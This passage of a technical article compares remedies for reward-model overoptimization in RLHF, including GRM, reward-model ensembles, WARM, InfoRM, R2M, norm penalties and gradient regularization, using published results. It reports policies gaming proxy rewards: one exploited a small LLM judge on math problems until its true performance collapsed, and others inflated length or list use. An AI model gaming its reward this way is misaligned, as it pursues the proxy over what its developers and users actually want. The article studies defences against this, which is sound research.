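The ordinary models' weaknesses appeared sooner with PPO, as their gold scores began to fall early in training while their proxy scores rose. With GRM as the proxy, both scores rose through one pass over the 20,000 training examples. In one published example, a user asked how to get a simple kite into the air. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model described the conversation and told the user to research wind conditions. The policy trained against GRM gave step-by-step instructions, although one step was to attach the kite to a sturdy pole.

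Yang and colleagues then randomly flipped 25% of the training labels and repeated the tests. Even the clearest pair then has the right label only 75% of the time, so an ideal reward model would never separate two responses by more than $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ points. A model that produces larger gaps is fitting the wrong labels or is overconfident about the right ones. Most of the other reward models overoptimized more severely than before, while GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not decline much afterwards. But random flips are easier to resist than many human errors. People tend to err on particular kinds of response, such as confident wrong answers, and a reward model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a real preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that synthetic noise may not reflect real data.

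GPT-4o also compared the final PPO policies on 100 prompts, with the order of the two responses randomized. With Gemma 2B reward models, the GRM-trained policy won 68% of the comparisons, lost 27% and tied the rest. With Mistral 7B reward models, it won 73% and lost 21%. These margins are too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 prompts.

### How far the optimization results can be trusted

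The PPO runs used no KL penalty and continued for a full pass over the data, so the GPT-4o comparison is between GRM's policy and one trained well past its best point. Given the best-of-n results, GRM would probably still have an advantage over a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and stopped at the right time, but the win rates don't measure how large that advantage would be.

The gold model is another weak point. It is Ray2333's *reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback*, a Mistral 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback and hosted by the same Hugging Face account as the GRM models. It has the same base as the 7-billion-parameter proxies, so it may share some of their errors. Shared errors should make both 7B proxies look better than they are, but would favor GRM only if GRM stayed closer to what the models have in common. GRM's advantage was larger at 7B than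 at 2B, where the proxy was a Gemma model. Either the shared base or the difference in size could explain this, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The gold model is also not very accurate. Lambert and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model, and it scored only 50.7% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section. Its average over the four main sections was about 77%, slightly below that of the 7B GRM trained on 40,000 pairs. A high gold score thus means agreement with another ordinary reward model of similar accuracy. The GPT-4o comparison is valuable because it does not depend on the gold model.

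A separate team found a case where GRM did overoptimize (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*). They trained a Gemma 2B GRM on the Skywork dataset and ran the optimization on prompts from Unified-Feedback, using the same gold model and range of best-of-n. GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n as the number of responses grew.

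This is a harder test of generalization than the original, in which training and optimization prompts came from the same collection. The decline is also harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues used Skywork's. Some of the decline could come from differences between Skywork's labels and those the gold model would give. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. They reported that GRM's training was unstable and sensitive to the weight on the text-generation loss. The sensitivity is consistent with Yang and colleagues' own finding that $\alpha$ was the most influential setting.

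Yang and colleagues tested no models above 10 billion parameters, citing limited computing resources. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization, so GRM may not help the much larger models now in use as much as it helped these smaller ones.

### A reproduction

In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their own GRM with different code. With Gemma 2B, a linear reward head and the SFT loss, their model scored 73.0% on RewardBench when trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and 73.2% when trained on 400,000. The original scores were 69.5% and 71.5%, so GRM's accuracy does not depend on its creators' implementation.

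The higher average with 40,000 pairs came almost entirely from Safety, where the reproduction scored 80.8% and the original 65.4%. That 15-point difference between two implementations of the same method is nearly three times the original gain over an ordinary reward model on Safety. Zhou and colleagues copied the ordinary model's scores from the original paper instead of retraining it. Their result therefore confirms GRM's score but does not test its advantage over the ordinary model, because the same code might have raised that model's score too.

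The experiments also used smaller training subsets. GRM's accuracy hardly changed between 400,000 and 40,000 pairs, but it fell steeply below that, to 64.1% with 10,000 pairs and 59.5% with 4,000.

Their reproduction served as a baseline for a further regularizer, which adds a loss that scores a response at every token and pulls neighboring scores together when the next token was predictable. This raised RewardBench accuracy to 75.8% with 40,000 pairs and 75.7% with 400,000. To test whether the improvement carried over to a policy, they generated eight responses per prompt, used each reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Gemma 2B on those pairs with DPO. A different gold model scored the results on about 500 test prompts. The average gold score rose from 0.676 to 0.678. In direct comparisons the new policy won 50.6% of the time and lost 47.3%, a difference of about 16 prompts,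 well within chance.

A 2.5-point gain on RewardBench thus barely improved the policy. GRM's advantage over the ordinary Gemma 2B model with 400,000 pairs was only 3.3 points, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that it would produce better policies. But the comparison may understate the value of a more reliable reward model, because choosing among eight responses is mild optimization, and a reward model's errors matter more when optimization is stronger.

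### The released models

Some GRM models on Hugging Face score much higher than those in the paper. *GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft* scores 91.5% on RewardBench, according to its model card, compared with 87.0% for the GRM it started from. The suffix "-ft" means it was trained further, on 80,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected and filtered for quality in *Skywork-Reward*. Most of the improvement was on Chat Hard, which rose from 67.8% to 86.2%, while the Chat score fell by 3 points.

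No released comparison shows how an ordinary reward model would score after the same extra training, so these scores can't be credited to the text-generation loss. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, the extra data seems to matter much more than that loss. Hugging Face lists the team's ordinary reward model at 73.7%, its GRM at 75.3%, and the GRM with further Skywork training at 84.7%.

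## How does GRM compare with ensembles and other remedies?

The main alternative to GRM is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GRM was usually more accurate than a three-member ensemble and needed about a third of the computation to score a response. However, stronger ensembles were available than the one they tested.

### Why ensembles help, and when they fail

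The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of $s$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. With $k$ members, the error of the average has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If each reward model's error has standard deviation $s$ and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to $0.45s$. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, averaging five models only reduces it to $0.92s$, and adding more models can't reduce it below $0.89s$.

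Averaging can also fail when a single member is badly wrong. Suppose four members score a bad response 1 and the fifth scores it 11, while all five score a good response 2. The bad response has the higher average, 3 against 2. Taking the minimum corrects this, because the bad response then scores 1. Subtracting half the variance of the members' scores from their average also works, and gives the bad response −5. But if all five members score the bad response 11, it wins under all three rules, because the members don't disagree and so the mistake can't be detected from their scores.

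Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can go wrong because the Bradley-Terry loss lets each member shift all its scores for a prompt by a different constant. These shifts don't change which response has the highest average, but a member whose scores are shifted far below the others' will set the minimum for every response, and the other members will have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each preference pair, which keeps every member's scores centered near zero.

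### Two tests of ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles using the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters per member. The members differed only in fine-tuning seed, which set the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. The gold model had 7 billion parameters.

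The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter members, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking their minimum score or penalizing variance did not.

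Under PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization, but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this larger penalty substantially lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and were less optimistic about ensembles. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

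Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. In a best-of-n test on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with outputs from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining seeds raised this to 90%. Averaging five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed raised it to 87.3%, less than half the gain.

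Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Training against a similar ensemble doubled the length of summaries. They argue that the members extrapolate in the same way on text far from the training data, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a score is right. GRM is not obviously safer from such errors when they come from the preference labels, because its reward head learns from the same labels.

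Researchers have also tried ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three linear heads, which was less prone to overoptimization under PPO than an ordinary reward model. The heads share hidden states, so a fault in those states can affect all three scores.

WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the ensemble members' weights instead of their scores, so only one model has to score each response. The members are all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so WARM can't benefit from differences in pretraining.

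### GRM against an ensemble

Yang and colleagues built their ensemble from three ordinary reward models fine-tuned with different random seeds. For the accuracy tests, they averaged the three models' scores, because taking the minimum made the ensemble less accurate. The table gives accuracy in percent for this ensemble and for GRM with the SFT loss.

| Test | Base model | GRM's reward head | Ensemble, 40,000 pairs | GRM, 40,000 pairs | Ensemble, 400,000 pairs | GRM, 400,000 pairs |
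|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2B | Default | 69.9 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | Gemma 2B | Default | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 2B | Default | 71.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | Default | 65.2 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | Linear | 65.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | Default | 69.3 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
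| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | Linear | 69.3 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 79.5 |

With Gemma 2B and 400,000 training pairs, GRM and the ensemble perform so similarly that chance could explain any of the differences. The ensemble leads by about 10 of 3,300 pairs on MT-Bench, and GRM leads by about 7 of 221 on HHH-Alignment. On RewardBench, which method scores higher depends on the reward head GRM uses.

With 40,000 pairs, GRM leads in every row. The largest gap is 9 points, for Mistral 7B on RewardBench. The ensemble's published overall score there is 69.3%, but its four section scores average 67.9%. At least one of the figures is wrong, though GRM is well ahead either way. GRM's lead with scarce data depends on the text-generation loss. With the DPO loss, it was about level with the ensemble on Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

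The feature-distortion account would predict a larger advantage for GRM over ensembles when data is scarce. If fine-tuning on a small dataset damages the pretrained features in much the same way whatever the random seed, the ensemble's members will share the resulting errors, and averaging will not remove them.

Yang and colleagues tried both the average and the minimum in best-of-n and PPO experiments. In best-of-n, both ensembles were more robust than the ordinary reward model, especially the one that used the minimum, but neither matched GRM's gold scores. Under PPO, the ensembles' gold scores began to fall early in training, like those of the other baselines.

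The minimum does badly in the published PPO examples. In the kite example, the policy trained against the average gave useful advice, while the one trained against the minimum wrote a few words and then repeated nonsense. The minimum-trained policy did the same on a trivia question. This is surprising, because the minimum is the more cautious rule. Perhaps all three members gave high scores to nonsense, which was unlike anything in their training data. The constants described earlier could also be responsible. Yang and colleagues do not mention centering the scores, and if one member's scores were much lower than the others', the policy would in effect have been trained against that member alone. Neither problem would show up in best-of-n, because the starting policy rarely writes such text.

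Yang and colleagues could have used a stronger ensemble. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four, and little more from a fifth. (*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, however, cites their work as showing no gain beyond three.) Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization under PPO, but Yang and colleagues used none. More varied members would probably have helped too. Pretraining several copies of Mistral 7B would be impractical, but an ensemble could combine reward models built on Gemma, Mistral and Llama, after putting their scores on a common scale. GRM therefore convincingly beats a basic ensemble when data is scarce, but how it compares with a well-designed one is unknown.

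### What each method costs

Training a three-member ensemble on 40,000 pairs would take about 91 GPU-hours with Gemma 2B or 281 with Mistral 7B, three times as long as training a single reward model. GRM needs only one training run, with some extra computation for the text-generation loss. Yang and colleagues did not report GRM's training time separately from that of an ordinary reward model. To score 405 responses per prompt for best-of-n, a three-member ensemble needs 1,215 passes through a reward model, while GRM needs 405.

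A developer with enough compute for an ensemble could instead train a larger reward model. Three Gemma 2B reward models take about as long to train as one Mistral 7B reward model and use roughly the same compute for scoring. On RewardBench, the ordinary Mistral model beat the Gemma ensemble by 3.0 points with 40,000 pairs and by 5.3 with 400,000. Gemma and Mistral differ in more than size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small ensemble is a poor use of compute when a larger base model is available.

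A developer could combine GRM with ensembling by training several GRMs and averaging their scores, though Yang and colleagues did not try this. Averaging might help less than it does with ordinary reward models, because the text-generation loss keeps every GRM's hidden states near the same pretrained features, which could make the models' errors more alike.

### Controlling the size of hidden states

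A text-generation loss is only one way to regularize hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead tried to limit the variation in hidden-state norms, which they blame for overoptimization. With a linear reward head, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \|w\| \, \|h\| \cos\psi,$$

where $w$ is the head's weight vector, $h$ is the hidden state and $\psi$ is the angle between them. In their experiments $\|w\|$ stayed close to 1, so training widened the gap between chosen and rejected scores mainly by changing the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew and became more variable, and the norms shifted on unfamiliar text.

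Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a batch of $B$ preference pairs, it is

$$\lambda \left( \frac{1}{2B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \big[ r(x_i, y_{c,i}) + r(x_i, y_{r,i}) \big] \right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Hong and colleagues argue that the penalty pushes back on each score in proportion to its size, but the formula does not do this. It depends only on the batch average, so it pushes equally on every score, and a batch with one score of 10 and one of −10 incurs no penalty. A penalty on the average squared score would behave as they describe. They did find that the norms varied less with the penalty, so it may work for a different reason.

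In their proxy-and-gold experiment, the gold score stopped improving during the second half of training against an ordinary reward model, but kept improving with the penalty. They also tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates easy comparisons from hard ones, where the differences are subtle.

| $\lambda$ | Hard accuracy (%) | Easy accuracy (%) | Overall (%) |
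|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised hard accuracy, lowered easy accuracy, and left the overall score unchanged. This may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that hard accuracy is the best predictor of how well the resulting policy performs, while easy accuracy barely predicts it. The model with $\lambda = 0$ came from another team, so training differences could have affected the comparison. But the model with the weakest penalty scored almost the same, and hard accuracy rose steadily as the penalty got stronger, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

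For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues used the model with $\lambda = 0.001$. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare responses, was 9.0%, against 8.4% with the ordinary reward model. Its responses were also 39% shorter, which is much more impressive than the 0.6-point gain. Their baselines did not include GRM, so there is no direct comparison of the two ways of regularizing hidden states.

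### Filtering or updating the reward model's information

InfoRM takes almost the opposite approach to GRM. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress the hidden state into a random vector before computing the score. A penalty limits how much information this vector carries about the text, while the Bradley-Terry loss trains it to predict preferences. This is meant to discard features such as length when they aren't needed. GRM instead trains the hidden states to keep the information needed to generate text, much of which is unrelated to preference. A model could use both methods, because InfoRM's compression happens after the hidden states.

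Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare policies trained with different reward models. Their main comparisons included three kinds of ensemble and WARM, but not GRM. With Llama 2 7B on helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM beat the one trained with an ordinary reward model 58.5% of the time and lost 13.9% of the time. Against the policy trained with an ensemble that used its members' minimum reward, it won 44.0% of the time and lost 17.7%.

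In all 16 combinations of four base models and four test sets, InfoRM beat WARM more often than it beat any of the ensembles, so WARM probably performed worse than the ensembles, though it needs less compute for scoring. The best way to combine an ensemble's scores varied by base model. InfoRM won least often against the minimum with the two Llama models, and against the average with Mistral and Qwen. A test that tries only one way of combining scores may therefore underestimate ensembles.

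Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced R2M in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. After each policy update, it retrains only the reward head and the component that processes those states, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole reward model. Adding R2M to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points.

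R2M updates the reward model without new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response with the highest current score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. This may help a mostly accurate reward model stay accurate as the policy changes. But if the model already scores a bad response highest, the update can reinforce the mistake, because R2M has no independent source of correction. GRM's limitation is that it stays fixed while the policy moves away from GRM's training data.

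Developers can also replace the reward head with a language model that writes its judgment as text. Such a judge fully retains its ability to generate text, but that alone does not make its reward reliable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school math problems using a language model as the judge. The judge had access to the correct answers, but it was very small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy learned to exploit it, and the policy's true performance collapsed.

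### Restricting the policy instead

The remaining remedies don't change the reward model, only how the policy learns from it. The most common is the KL penalty. In the experiments of Miao and colleagues, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did slightly better than InfoRM without one on prompts about harmlessness, winning 37.8% to 29.7% with Qwen2.5 7B and 27.3% to 25.1% with Llama 3 8B. It did much worse on helpfulness, losing 62.1% to 14.7% and 63.1% to 12.1%, probably because staying close to the starting policy prevents new harmful behavior but also limits how much its helpfulness can improve.

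The PPO experiments with GRM lack a KL penalty baseline, so a KL penalty might have provided some of GRM's advantage more simply. It probably would not have replaced GRM entirely. Eisenstein and colleagues found that better reward models and KL penalties complement each other, since training with an ensemble produced better responses than training with a single reward model at the same distance from the starting policy.

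Ackermann and colleagues note that a KL penalty slows training, and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose gradient regularization as a replacement. If $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\phi$ its weights, the policy maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma \, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. This term steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the weights causes a large change in reward. The argument assumes that similar responses have similar true quality. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must then be wrong, so sharp peaks are likely to be errors. To estimate the extra term, the method computes the gradient a second time at slightly altered weights, which adds to the cost of each update.

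In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, GPT judges preferred policies trained with gradient regularization to those trained with a KL penalty, and gradient regularization prevented the collapse in the math experiment. Their theory covers continuous actions, not text, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out broad regions where the proxy reward is wrong. For example, if a reward model gives high scores to every long, padded answer, the policy can settle on such answers without reaching a sharp peak. Fixing this kind of error requires a better reward model, so gradient regularization complements GRM more than it replaces it.
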